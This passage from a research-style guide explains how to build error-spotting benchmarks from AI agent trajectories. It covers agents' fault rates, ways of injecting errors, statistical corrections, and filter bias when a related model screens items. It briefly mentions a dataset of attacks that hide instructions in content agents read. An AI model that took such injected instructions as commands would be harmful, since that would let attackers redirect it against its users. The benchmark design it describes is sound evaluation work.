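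Finally, two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. They first labeled ten steps separately and agreed closely (κ = 0.937), then reviewed 2,149 claims from 300 other steps. Of these, 93.3% were correct, 2.9% were not checkable claims, and 3.8% had the wrong type. They sampled only steps where the extractor had found claims and reviewed only those claims, so the check does not show how many it missed.

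Missed claims matter less to a test maker than wrong ones, as long as the extractor doesn't consistently miss one kind of claim. *Peerify* used a small, cheap extractor for this reason. Its F1 score was 0.707, compared with 0.895 and 0.915 for two stronger models, mostly because it missed more claims. Its precision was 0.889.

### How many claims were wrong

In the coding study, a second AI system, the *assessment agent*, then checked each extracted claim. It worked in a fresh copy of the original code, where it could read files, run tests and consult library documentation. It did not see the coding agent's patch or whether the patch had passed. It had to cite evidence for every claim it called supported or refuted, and it could leave a claim unresolved.

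The agent supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and left 7.1% unresolved. The table gives the results by type, counting every refuted claim as faulty.

| What the claim is about | Example | Share of claims | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original code | What a library function expects as input | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| What the task requires | Which error the program must raise when no command is given | 31.9% | 5.5% |
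| How a fix would work | Searching in reverse order gives priority to the newest entry | 22.0% | 14.7% |
| Where the code falls short | A method throws away a result that it should return | 2.3% | At least 10.2% for every model |

Agents made the fewest mistakes about requirements, which they could usually read in the task description. They often had to base claims about the code on files they had only partly read, and their claims about a fix were predictions of how unwritten code would behave.

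The researchers then reviewed all 896 refuted claims from 40 trajectories and confirmed 773 of them (86.3%). Applying that rate to the whole set, they estimate that at least 9.6% of claims were faulty (11.2% × 0.863). The percentages in the table do not include this correction.

Among the confirmed faults, 53.3% were *misstatements*, in which the agent named the right thing but got its behavior wrong. For example, one agent claimed that asking a list for an item at an invalid position returns 0, when it returns the first item. Another 24.7% were *overgeneralizations*, claims that are true in some cases but stated too broadly. In 11.3%, the agent referred to the wrong thing or to something that did not exist, and in 10.7% it left out a relevant case. A checker that only confirmed that every function in a claim exists would therefore miss most of these faults.

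The researchers did not look for faults among the claims that the assessment agent had accepted, because there were too many to check, so 9.6% is a lower bound. When they traced failed patches by hand, they found 182 faulty claims that had led to defects. The assessment agent had refuted 150 of these (82.4%), which gives some indication of how much it missed. It may have done better or worse on faults that led to no defect.

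A lack of evidence does not make a claim false. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) checked claims in financial agents' answers first against the evidence in the agents' trajectories and then against outside sources. The outside sources confirmed between 43% and 91% of the claims that had no support in the trajectory, so it would have been wrong to count these as hallucinations. Test makers should therefore leave unresolved claims out of their items, since such claims are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

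### Wrong statements among the distractors

These fault rates are a problem for tests that take distractors straight from a trajectory. With three unchecked distractors and independent faults, a 9.6% fault rate means that about 26% of items (1 − 0.904³) contain more than one wrong statement. A perfect checker that chose at random among the wrong statements would score only about 86.5%. The statement that the test maker alters also has a 9.6% chance of already being wrong, in which case altering it might make it true.

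The 26% estimate assumes independence and is probably too high for distractors from a single run, because some runs contain many more faults than others. The coding trajectories had a mean of 21.4 refuted claims and a median of 14, and two had 128 each. When faults cluster like this, fewer items contain a wrong distractor, but more of those items contain two or three.

Using only successful runs would not avoid the problem, because 205 of the 212 successful coding runs (96.7%) also contained at least one refuted claim, including both of the runs with 128. Some of these errors were harmless. In one case, an agent claimed that all of a browser's compatibility fixes used automatically generated names. One of them did not, but the agent's new fix did, so its patch worked. In other cases, the patch was defective but still passed the tests.

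Failed runs averaged 25.2 refuted claims, compared with 17.9 in successful runs, mostly because failed runs contained more claims of every kind. The fault rate was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points lower in successful runs than in failed runs, depending on the model. Even if using only successful runs cut the rate from 9.6% to 7.5%, about 21% of items would still have a wrong distractor.

Other studies report errors in a smaller share of successful runs, but they counted errors more narrowly. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* found errors in 36.9% of successful trajectories, counting only mistakes that affected the path to the answer and that the agent had not recovered from. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to physics questions, which are much shorter than an agent's run. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about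 16%) contained a false step. The coding study's count is more relevant here because distractors can contain errors of every kind, including ones that no later step used.

Checking each claim helps much more than selecting successful runs. If the assessment agent catches 82.4% of all faults, as it did for faults that led to defects, the true fault rate would be about 11.7%, and about 2.5% of the claims it supported would be wrong. With three distractors drawn from the supported claims, about 7% of items would contain a second wrong statement. This rough estimate suggests that people still need to review the finished items.

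A test maker could also use only claims about requirements, which are the most reliable. Since 5.5% of these claims are refuted, about 16% of items would have a wrong distractor even without any checking. But the test would leave out claims about how code behaves, which are more common and more often wrong.

### What makes a set of statements varied

A thousand items can test much less than they appear to if they mostly repeat the same few problems. A set can also be varied in some ways but not in others.

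| Aspect | What a lack of variety looks like | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Many items ask about the same code or the same trip | The number of tasks, and items per task |
| Claim type | Nearly every item is about what the task requires | The share of each type |
| Position in the run | Every statement comes from the opening steps | The step number divided by the length of the run |
| Source model | One model wrote all the reasoning | The share from each model |
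| Wording | Many statements paraphrase one another | The similarity between statements |
| Evidence needed | The answer is always in the latest tool result | How many passages a checker has to combine |

For aspects with categories, the *effective number* of categories is a useful measure of variety. If category *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the set, the effective number is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). It equals the actual number of categories when all are equally common, and falls toward 1 as a single category makes up more of the set. The coding claims have four types but an effective number of about 3.1, because few of the claims concern shortcomings in the code.

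The *Vendi score* applies the same idea to items that have no fixed categories. The eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n*, where *K* is a table of the similarities between all *n* items, replace the shares in the formula. The score ranges from 1, if the items are identical, to *n*, if they have nothing in common. *Video-Index* (2026) used it to compare tests of video understanding, and a typical sample of 200 questions scored only 32. The score depends on how the researcher measures similarity, so it is better for comparing sets than as an absolute count.

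Some of these aspects are linked, so selecting statements by one changes the mix of the others. In the coding trajectories, checkable claims covered 29.3% of the reasoning in the second tenth of the run, the highest share, and 11.9% in the last tenth, the lowest. Depending on the model, 61% to 77% of claims about fixes came in the first half. Claims about requirements made up half of the checkable text in the last tenth, when agents reviewed their work. A test maker who sampled only from the end of runs would therefore get many requirement claims and fewer natural errors.

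The source model also affects what the claims are about. Requirements were the subject of 49.4% of the claims from Qwen3.6-27B, but 26.9% of those from its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model made a similar number of claims about requirements, but more than three times as many about how the existing code behaved.

### Quotas

The simplest way to get variety is to set quotas. If a test maker draws 1,000 claims at random from the coding study, about 23 will describe where the code falls short, too few to measure how well a model checks them. A quota of 250 claims per type solves this, and the coding data contain about 1,760 claims of even the rarest type.

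But an equal quota gives that type about 11 times its natural weight, so the overall score no longer shows how well a model would do on claims in their natural proportions. The test maker can report a separate score for each type or reweight the results to match those proportions.

Setting a quota for every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. For example, 100 tasks, four claim types, four source models and three parts of a run give 4,800 combinations, far more than the number of items. Test makers can instead set a separate quota for each attribute, but then some combinations may never appear. All the claims about fixes could come from one model, for instance. Quotas also depend on correct labels and don't prevent two items from being paraphrases of each other.

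### Removing near-duplicates

Agents repeat themselves, and several agents working on the same task will make many of the same claims. Counting the words two statements share can find repeats, but it misses paraphrases. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on verifying claims, first removed claims with high word overlap and then used *embeddings* to filter the rest. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, and statements with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares each pair by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and drops a statement if it is too close to one already kept.

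It is hard to choose how similar two statements must be to count as duplicates. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of methods for breaking text into claims, tried several similarity cut-offs. At 0.80, the program could treat "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" as duplicates. At 0.95, it missed paraphrases such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". The study settled on 0.92 for its own embedding model and data.

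That figure may not work elsewhere. In *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a library of instructions for agents, seven embedding models flagged between 49% and 93% of the entries as near-duplicates at a cut-off of 0.9. On inspection, the most similar pairs were related but distinct entries. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) suggests a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6 for finding equivalent programming problems. A test maker therefore has to read a sample of pairs and choose a cut-off that suits the embedding model and the statements.

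In error-spotting tests, it is safer to remove duplicates before altering any statements, because a true statement and its altered version may differ by only a word or two. For example, "the $140 covers one night" and "the $140 covers both nights" are likely to have similar embeddings, although only one is true. A program that searched the finished items might discard an altered statement as a duplicate of the statement it contradicts. The program should also compare whole items with each other, not the options within an item, since good distractors are close to the altered statement in topic and style.

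Duplicates within and between sources are worth counting separately because they have different remedies. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) did this for descriptions of software tools that agents can use. Among real tools, every near-duplicate pair came from a single provider, whereas in one popular benchmark nearly all the duplicates were spread across different tasks. For agent statements, duplicates within a trajectory mean that the agent repeated itself, and limiting the number of items per trajectory reduces them. Duplicates between trajectories are more likely when the runs share a task, so using more tasks reduces them.

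### The cost of taking many items from one run

Even when no two statements are alike, items from the same trajectory are not fully independent. A model that misunderstands a piece of software may get every item about it wrong. The score then depends heavily on which trajectories the test maker chose, and a simple calculation that treats every item as independent gives too small a margin of error.

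The standard correction is the *design effect*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety tests whose prompts come from shared templates. If each trajectory supplies *m* items, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the *intra-cluster correlation*, the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same trajectory. It is 0 if those results are unrelated, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each trajectory's items right. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

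Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 20 from each of 50 trajectories, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the test gives as much information as 1,000 / 4.8 ≈ 208 independent items. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between such samples of items, grows by a factor of √4.8 ≈ 2.19. For a model that scores 70%, it rises from 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

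The next table shows what happens if the same 1,000 items come from more trajectories, with ρ still at 0.2.

| Trajectories | Items from each | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error at a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 500 | 2 | 833 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | ±3.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 208 | ±6.2 points |

Writing more items about the same 50 trajectories would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 50 / 0.2 = 250, however many the test maker added. A coding run supplies 191 claims on average, which makes it tempting to take many from each.

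The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and no measurement appears to have been published for statements from agent trajectories. In related tests, ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at about 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template with different details, but at only 0.034 for a typical agent on software tasks from the same repository. With 20 items from each of 50 trajectories, these values would give effective sample sizes of about 66 and 608. Items about the same few facts probably have a ρ nearer the high end of this range.

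*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.90. Its effective sample size is only 127 to 133, and the benchmark could not statistically separate the three leading models.

Qiu also tested how well the formula predicts real results. The standard deviation of the score on 100 mathematics problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The formula underestimated such increases by 13% to 21% because it does not account for drawing from a small pool without replacement, but it is still accurate enough for planning a test.

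Once the results are in, a researcher can calculate the standard error from them directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same trajectory. If a model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found that the corrected standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

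Another method is to resample whole groups of items many times and measure how much the score varies. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's mathematics experiments, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10.

The groups also have to be large enough to keep related items together. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each physics question, so they resampled whole questions rather than individual solutions. The same issue arises with agent trajectories when several models attempt the same task. In the coding study, all four models worked on the same 100 tasks, so 48 of those trajectories might cover only 12 tasks. If claims about the same code are equally easy or hard whichever agent made them, a test built from those trajectories would have 12 independent groups rather than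 48.

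## Putting an error into correct reasoning

Once test makers have a varied set of true statements, they have to make one statement in each item false. They can edit it by rule, have a language model rewrite it, adapt a mistake that people have already found in a similar run, or make the agent itself go wrong partway through a run. Weaker models also make plenty of errors on their own. In most datasets built in these ways, the task is to find the faulty step or agent in a whole run, so a writer of multiple-choice items has to adapt them.

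### The human-labeled starting point

Much of this work builds on Who&When, the 2025 collection of 184 naturally occurring failures in which experts marked the decisive error. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that the labeling took roughly 85 hours and that the best automated method at the time found the marked step in 14.2% of runs. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a disagreement rate above 50% among the annotators.

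Methods have improved since then, but the task is still hard. *ReCast* reads a language model's internal activations as it processes a run, and a small trained network ranks the steps. It found the marked step in 45.4% of failures from algorithm-designed systems and 33.3% from hand-built ones, compared with 16.4% and 5.8% for random guessing. The best method that only prompts a model scored 39.8% and 24.1%. Asking a model about one step at a time found 22% to 27% of the errors across all 184 runs in *DeFA*.

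The collection is also too small to distinguish between similar scores. *ReCast*'s score of 45.4% comes from 124 runs, which gives a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

### Changing one statement, or everything that follows from it

Suppose the test maker wants the hotel agent to get the lodging cost wrong. In the original chain, one night costs $140, two nights cost $280, and $420 of the $700 budget remains. The test maker changes the second statement to "two nights cost $140" and then has to decide what to do about the third.

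A *local* change leaves the third statement unchanged. The remaining $420 is still correct, but it now contradicts the statement before it, since $700 minus $140 is $560. A model could use this contradiction to find the error without looking at the search result. The nightly price and the remaining budget both imply that lodging costs $280, so the altered statement is the one that doesn't fit.

The test maker can instead *carry the change forward* and write that $560 remains. The chain then reads smoothly, much as it would if a real agent had made the mistake. But the third statement is also false, so an item that asks which statement is false has two right answers.

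| Version | Two nights cost | Budget left | Which statements are false? | Which do not follow from the one before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $280 | $420 | None | None |
| Local change | $140 | $420 | Lodging | Lodging and budget left |
| Carried forward | $140 | $560 | Lodging and budget left | Lodging |

The wording of the question has to match the kind of change. If only one statement is changed, the test maker can ask which statement is false. If later steps carry the change forward, the test maker has to ask which step does not follow from the one before it. Asking for the earliest error gives a single answer in both cases, but the item then has to show the order of the statements.

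A test maker who prefers the smoother version can also leave the other false statements out of the answer options. The options would then include the altered lodging cost and claims that do not depend on it, such as the length of the trip. This is harder when the error comes early in a long run, because most of what the agent writes afterward may depend on it.

### Editing by rule

A short program can make the simplest edits. For example, it can replace "$280" in a statement with another amount, then redo the calculation to confirm that the new amount is wrong. Other rules insert "not", change "some" to "all", or swap two steps. MWP-MISTAKE, a set of mathematics word problems, combines rule-based edits with errors from smaller models. Rule-based edits take little computation, other researchers can reproduce them exactly, and the errors do not reflect the tendencies of any language model.

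But a rule changes words without regard to their meaning. If "lodging costs less than $300" becomes "lodging costs less than $350", the statement is still true. Inserting "not" into "the hotel is cheap because it is far from the station" gives a sentence that could mean either that the hotel is expensive or that it is cheap for some other reason.

Of the ways to insert an error, swapping two steps suits multiple-choice items least. If the steps are independent, the new order is as good as the old one. If one depends on the other, the order is wrong but both statements are still true, so neither can be the faulty step the item asks for.

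Rules can also imitate only some of the mistakes that agents make. Deleting a qualifier can imitate an overgeneralization, but it is hard to write a rule that produces a believable misstatement about how something behaves. Such misstatements were the most common fault in the coding study from the previous section.

### Asking a language model for a particular error

A language model can make a change that fits the subject. The test maker gives the model the task, the evidence and a true statement, names a kind of error, and asks for the smallest change that would introduce that error. Asking the model to explain the flaw also helps, because a reviewer can then check whether the explanation is right.

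In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used this method to study whether models' stated reasoning determines their answers. They showed OpenAI's o3 three handwritten examples and asked it to write reasoning in which a subtle flaw, such as a miscalculation or a misread passage, led to a particular wrong answer. They also asked it to describe the flaw.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole runs to build a dataset called TrajBench. They started with 37,625 expert runs covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and household tasks, used a model to check them, and kept the 34,436 whose reasoning looked sound. In each of these they altered one step, usually in the middle of the run. A language model then wrote the rest of the run, under instructions to stay consistent with the error, so the error carries forward into later steps.

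This worked for 31,742 runs. In the others, the model refused or returned text in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues paired every altered run with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs. People then reviewed a sample of 500 and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

Most of these errors would not work in a multiple-choice item. About a third of the altered runs contain a mistake that makes the task fail, and the agent in some of those runs calls the wrong tool without claiming anything false. Another third contain needless loops or detours. In the rest, the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. A test maker would mainly want the runs where the model replaced a sound thought with a logical flaw or a false belief about the situation.

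It is also unclear how a real agent would have behaved after these errors, because a language model simulated the rest of each run. Some agents would have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

For *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the agents rather than only editing text. They collected tasks that six multi-agent systems could solve with the models' randomness minimized (a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed). A second language model, the manipulator, then interfered with one or more agents, following a plan that specified which of 14 kinds of error each should make. It either altered the agent's input or replaced its output. For example, it might add an infinite loop in a programming task or a plausible miscalculation in a mathematics task.

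Kong and colleagues kept a run only if it failed after they inserted an error, which left 9,533 runs. The 14 kinds of error come from an earlier analysis of more than 150 natural failures, so they are mistakes that agents actually make. But many, such as withholding information from a colleague or skipping a check, don't involve a false statement.

The labels in Aegis name the faulty agents and their kinds of error. A run can have several faulty agents, which makes scoring harder. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a version of F1, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A multiple-choice item with one correct answer avoids this problem.

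They also found 417 places where a name in the labels matched no agent in the conversation. In 275 of these, the names differed only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. An automatically generated label can therefore be wrong for trivial reasons, even when the test maker knows exactly which error was inserted.

### Making the agent err in mid-run

A test maker can also have the agent make the mistake itself. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, does this in 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video. It is the largest failure dataset discussed here apart from TrajBench.

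The researchers start with a successful run and replay it exactly up to a chosen step. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that they do this using stored tool results and checks on web browser sessions. At the chosen step, they add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it err, and the agent continues from there. The label records which agent made the error, the step where it happened, and the type of error.

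One of the systems is ALFAgent, which carries out household tasks in a text game. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, although it had noted in an earlier step that the book was not there. "The book is ready to be placed" could be the key of a multiple-choice item, with the earlier observation as the evidence against it. In another run, the agent picks up a CD when the task calls for a cellphone.

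The benchmark's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds of error. Hallucinations, numerical errors and misidentified objects usually produce a false statement, but stopping too early or using the wrong output format usually does not. According to Xu and Gao, only two of the eight text systems record the agents' reasoning, so a test maker could not extract reasoning statements from the other six. The two systems that record reasoning account for 3,587 of the 6,257 text runs, or 57%.

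The main advantage of this method is that the steps after the error show what the agent really did next. The error affects later steps wherever the agent relies on it and stops spreading once the agent notices it. The test maker therefore cannot predict which later statements will be false and has to check each one.

Interrupting a run can leave traces too. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, Xu and Gao found that the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step because the resumed steps had none. Anyone could find the error without reading the text, by picking the last step with reasoning. If a test maker extracted statements from these runs, the false one would always come from the last step that had any. The fault is avoidable, since reasoning almost always continues to the end of the run in smolagents, the other system with recorded reasoning.

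Models score much higher on Who&When Pro than on the original Who&When. In *ReCast*'s experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time, found 63.6% of the injected errors, but only 32.0% and 19.0% of the errors in the two parts of Who&When. Some of the difference comes from having fewer steps to choose from, because random guessing also did better on Who&When Pro (25.7%). *ReCast* itself reached 91.4% after training on other runs from Who&When Pro. That score could reflect skill at finding errors, familiarity with this benchmark's way of injecting them, or both.

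### Adapting errors that people have labeled

To build their dataset, CORRECT-Error, Yu and colleagues gave the rewriting model real mistakes to copy, so that it didn't have to invent the details from only the name of an error type. They collected successful runs and a smaller set of failed runs in which people had marked the error, then matched each successful run with the most similar failed one. A language model such as GPT-5 decided where a comparable mistake would fit and how to adapt it. GPT-5 then wrote the faulty action in the style of the original run.

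For example, the agent planning the Fort Lauderdale trip recorded a nightly price as the total for two nights. In a run about renting a car, the agent could make the same mistake by recording a daily rate as the price for the week.

The dataset contains over 2,000 runs from seven sources, including multi-step questions, planning, mathematics and science, and generating it took more than 3 billion tokens. Yu and colleagues showed four experts an equal mix of synthetic and human-labeled failures without revealing which were which. The experts mistook 47.1% of the synthetic runs for genuine ones, which supports the claim that the errors look realistic. However, a run could have fooled the experts even if its label pointed to the wrong step.

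The method also depends on the failures it starts from. It can vary the mistakes in them but is unlikely to produce a kind that nobody has labeled. Yu and colleagues argue that real errors recur, and found that more than 80% of the failures in Who&When closely resemble at least one other. Their method for diagnosing failures, CORRECT, therefore retrieves summaries of similar past errors. A benchmark made by adapting past errors may favor CORRECT over methods that use only the run being diagnosed.

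### Using errors that models make unprompted

Test makers can also collect errors from ordinary runs instead of injecting them, often using weaker models, which make more errors. They give a model the task, let it finish, and look for false statements in its reasoning. The coding study's estimates imply that its 400 runs contain more than 7,000 such statements. If the distractors come from the same run as the error, the same model wrote every statement in the item.

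Finding the mistakes a model makes on its own is slow for people and unreliable for models. A weak model's mistakes may also be too obvious to test a strong model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, automated the search for decisive errors. They gave an analyzer model a failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. Working through the steps in order from the first, the analyzer proposed a small correction to each, and the system reran everything after it. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled the decisive error.

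This search can stop too early by chance, because a rerun sometimes succeeds even when nothing has been fixed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of failures. If every rerun had that chance of succeeding, and ten harmless steps came before the real error, the search would stop too early about half the time (1 − 0.931¹⁰ ≈ 0.51). Repeating each rerun would reduce the problem. The search can also label a sound step as the error if the analyzer's correction gives the agent extra help, because that help may be enough for the run to succeed.

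Zhang and colleagues also injected errors into successful runs. They picked random steps, corrupted the action at each, and kept the new run if it failed. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs from six multi-agent systems and six sets of tasks.

The table compares the datasets.

| Dataset | Failed runs | Source of the error | What the label names | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
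| Who&When | 184 | Natural | Agent and step | Expert annotation |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | An instruction to the agent at one step | Agent, step and kind of error | Exact replay of the steps before the error |
| AgenTracer | Over 2,000 | Natural errors and corrupted actions | Agent and step | Reruns after each change |
| Aegis | 9,533 | A model alters an agent's input or output | Agents and kinds of error | The run succeeded before the change and failed after it |
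| CORRECT-Error | Over 2,000 | Adapted from human-labeled failures | Step | Blind comparison with human-labeled failures |
| TrajBench | 31,742 | A model alters one step and writes the rest | Step | Human review of 500 runs |

### Checking an altered item

Whichever method the test maker uses, the finished item can fail in several ways.

| What should hold | How the item can fail |
|---|---|
| The altered statement is false | "The hotel has rooms on Friday" becomes "on Saturday", and it has rooms on both days |
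| The original statement was true | The agent had misread the price, and the change happens to correct it |
| The other statements are still true | The remaining budget changed along with the lodging cost |
| The error matters | The item changes the hotel's opening year, which nobody uses |
| A reader can find the error from the context | The item leaves out the search result |

A program can confirm that an altered calculation is wrong, but most statements need a reader to check them against the evidence. Even after TrajBench's makers filtered the dataset, reviewers disputed 5.5% of its labelled locations. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score only about 94.5%.

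The original statement can be false even if it comes from a successful run, as the coding study showed. The exact replay in Who&When Pro shows that the agent could still succeed after the steps that precede the injected error, but those steps may contain errors of their own. If they do, the injected error is not the first, and a model that names the earlier one is marked wrong.

After the alteration, the test maker has to check the remaining statements, even if they were all true before. A practical way is to check each option against only the task and the tool results. In the hotel item, this would catch the changed budget.

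Restarting the agent with the error in place can show whether it matters, but a single failure is weak evidence. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of restarts from a certain step. If the test maker makes harmless changes there and keeps the runs that fail, 20% of the changes will look decisive. Researchers can measure the effect of a change by comparing it with reruns that leave the step as it was:

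effect = Pr(failure | altered step) − Pr(failure | original step)

*ReplayRCA* uses such a comparison when it tests corrections, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* calls the unaltered reruns placebos. Reducing the models' randomness, as in Aegis, also helps, but it may not be enough. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed 536 failures three times each. All 1,608 replays matched the recorded steps exactly, but the failures did not always recur.

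Keeping only the runs that fail also changes which errors end up in the test. If agents catch the obvious mistakes and recover, the remaining errors will be harder to spot than errors in general. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of agents that look up documents to answer questions, counts how often agents recover from an injected error and scores attempts to locate the error only on the runs that stayed wrong. A multiple-choice test can include harmless errors, but its makers should record which ones they are.

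The last check is whether a competent reader could find the error when shown only what the tested model will see. In *RFEval*, two graduate students reviewed each item in a sample and made the same decision about 85.5% of them. But they also saw o3's explanation of the flaw, so the review shows that they accepted the flaws, not that they could have found them unaided.

The item may also give too little context to identify the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* criticizes existing benchmarks for recording only what agents wrote and omitting the inputs that developers use when debugging. If the hotel agent read the price on a page that the log does not include, no reader can tell whether $140 covers one night or two. When several careful people miss an error, the test maker should check for missing evidence before concluding that the item is difficult.

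### When the filter resembles the models under test

Reviewing thousands of items by hand is expensive, so test makers often have a language model review them first. For *RFEval*, GPT-5 checked whether each flawed piece of reasoning was coherent, believable, and likely to lead a reader to one particular wrong answer. This cut the set from 8,499 items to 7,186.

Such filters make mistakes. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's dataset covers a different kind of injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It includes 1,500 harmless runs with legitimate content that looks like an attack. These fooled the language model that screened the data, so the researchers had to rely on a hand audit of 1,200 runs instead. A filter for error-spotting items could likewise throw out true statements that look wrong, and these are some of the best distractors.

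The filter's mistakes are a bigger problem if the tested models share them. Suppose a test maker keeps an item only if the filter picks the intended key. This removes some badly made items, but also good items that the filter found too hard. A tested model from the same family probably finds many of the same items hard, so removing them raises its score more than other models' scores. If the test maker instead removes the items that the filter solves, to make the test harder, the related model is at a disadvantage.

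The size of the bias depends on how often the two models succeed on the same items. Write *p* for the tested model's accuracy on all items, *f* for the filter's accuracy, and *b* for the share of items that both get right. The covariance *c* = *b* − *pf* is zero if their successes are unrelated. The tested model's score then becomes:

- *p* + *c*/*f* on the items that the filter solved
- *p* − *c*/(1 − *f*) on the items that the filter missed

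In a hypothetical example, a filter and two models each solve 70% of all items. The first model is related to the filter, and the items they both solve make up 59.5% of the total. For the second model, which is unrelated to the filter, that overlap is 52.5%.

| Tested model | All items | Items the filter solved | Items the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the filter | 70% | 85% | 35% |
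| Unrelated | 70% | 75% | 58% |

The two models are equally good, but filtering puts the related one either 10 points ahead or 23 points behind. These numbers are invented, but models from the same family do make similar judgments, as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did in the restart experiments by Shen and colleagues.

*RFEval* shows how easily this situation arises. OpenAI models wrote and filtered its items, and two of the twelve models that Han and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also came from OpenAI. This overlap doesn't show that the results are biased, particularly as *RFEval* measures something other than error-spotting. One could check for bias by comparing the models' rankings before and after filtering.

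Test makers can reduce the bias by using filters from several developers and leaving those models and their close relatives out of the ranking. They should also have people review a sample of the discarded items, because people who see only the surviving items can't tell what the filter wrongly removed. Xu and Gao had a small version of this problem because they used GPT-4.1, one of the models they were testing, to check that reworded reasoning had kept its meaning. They also reviewed 60 of the pairs of original and reworded reasoning by hand, and judged 56 equivalent and 4 slightly different.

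## Whether injected errors resemble real ones

When test makers inject errors, they know where the errors are, but an agent working normally might never make those errors. A model could then do well on the test and still miss the mistakes that agents make. "Realistic" can mean at least five things here, and an injected error can be realistic in one sense but not another.

| Respect | Question to ask | How an error in the hotel trip could fall short |
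|---|---|---|
| Type | Do agents make this kind of error, and how often? | Half the items involve a confusion of currencies, which the agent rarely makes |
| Position | Do errors occur at this point in a run? | Every error comes halfway through the planning |
| Plausibility | Would a careful reader believe that an agent wrote this? | "The hotel charges $14,000 a night" |
| Effect on later steps | Do later steps use the error as they would in a real run? | The agent misreads the price, but its remaining budget is still right |
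| Own error | Would a model like the one under test make this error itself? | The test gives a strong model slips that only weak models make |

### Types of error

Error types are the easiest to compare, because a test maker can sort both sets of errors and count them. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied how many of an agent's planned actions a checking model should review at once. They made 200 faulty plans for a simulated shop, each by replacing one action in a correct plan. In 40 of these, the new action affected the wrong customer, for example by canceling somebody else's order. None of the 113 errors that an agent made on its own was of this kind. If those 113 errors were independent, the true share of wrong-customer errors among the agent's mistakes is probably below 3%, compared with 20% in the injected set.

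A test maker can correct for this by reweighting the results. Han and colleagues dropped the errors involving the wrong customer and recalculated their results for every possible mix of the other two types (wrong details and unrequested actions). Their main conclusion, that checkers separate good plans from bad ones better when they review only a few actions at a time, held for all three checkers in this analysis. But reweighting by type doesn't correct for the other four ways injected errors can differ from real ones.

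The natural mix of errors also depends on the agent, so a mix that is realistic for one agent may be unrealistic for another. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* compares the first errors of research agents built on three models. GPT-5's errors involved evidence more often than the others', for instance when it treated an unchecked claim as established. Gemini 2.5 Pro's more often involved the conditions set by the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's were more evenly divided between the two. In coding agents, over half of the confirmed faults were misstatements about how something behaves.

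The type of an error is also linked to where it occurs. In the research agents' runs, errors about which candidates to consider were concentrated in the search stage, while errors about evidence were concentrated around verification and the final answer. An injector that chooses the type and the step independently will produce combinations that rarely occur in practice.

### Position in the run

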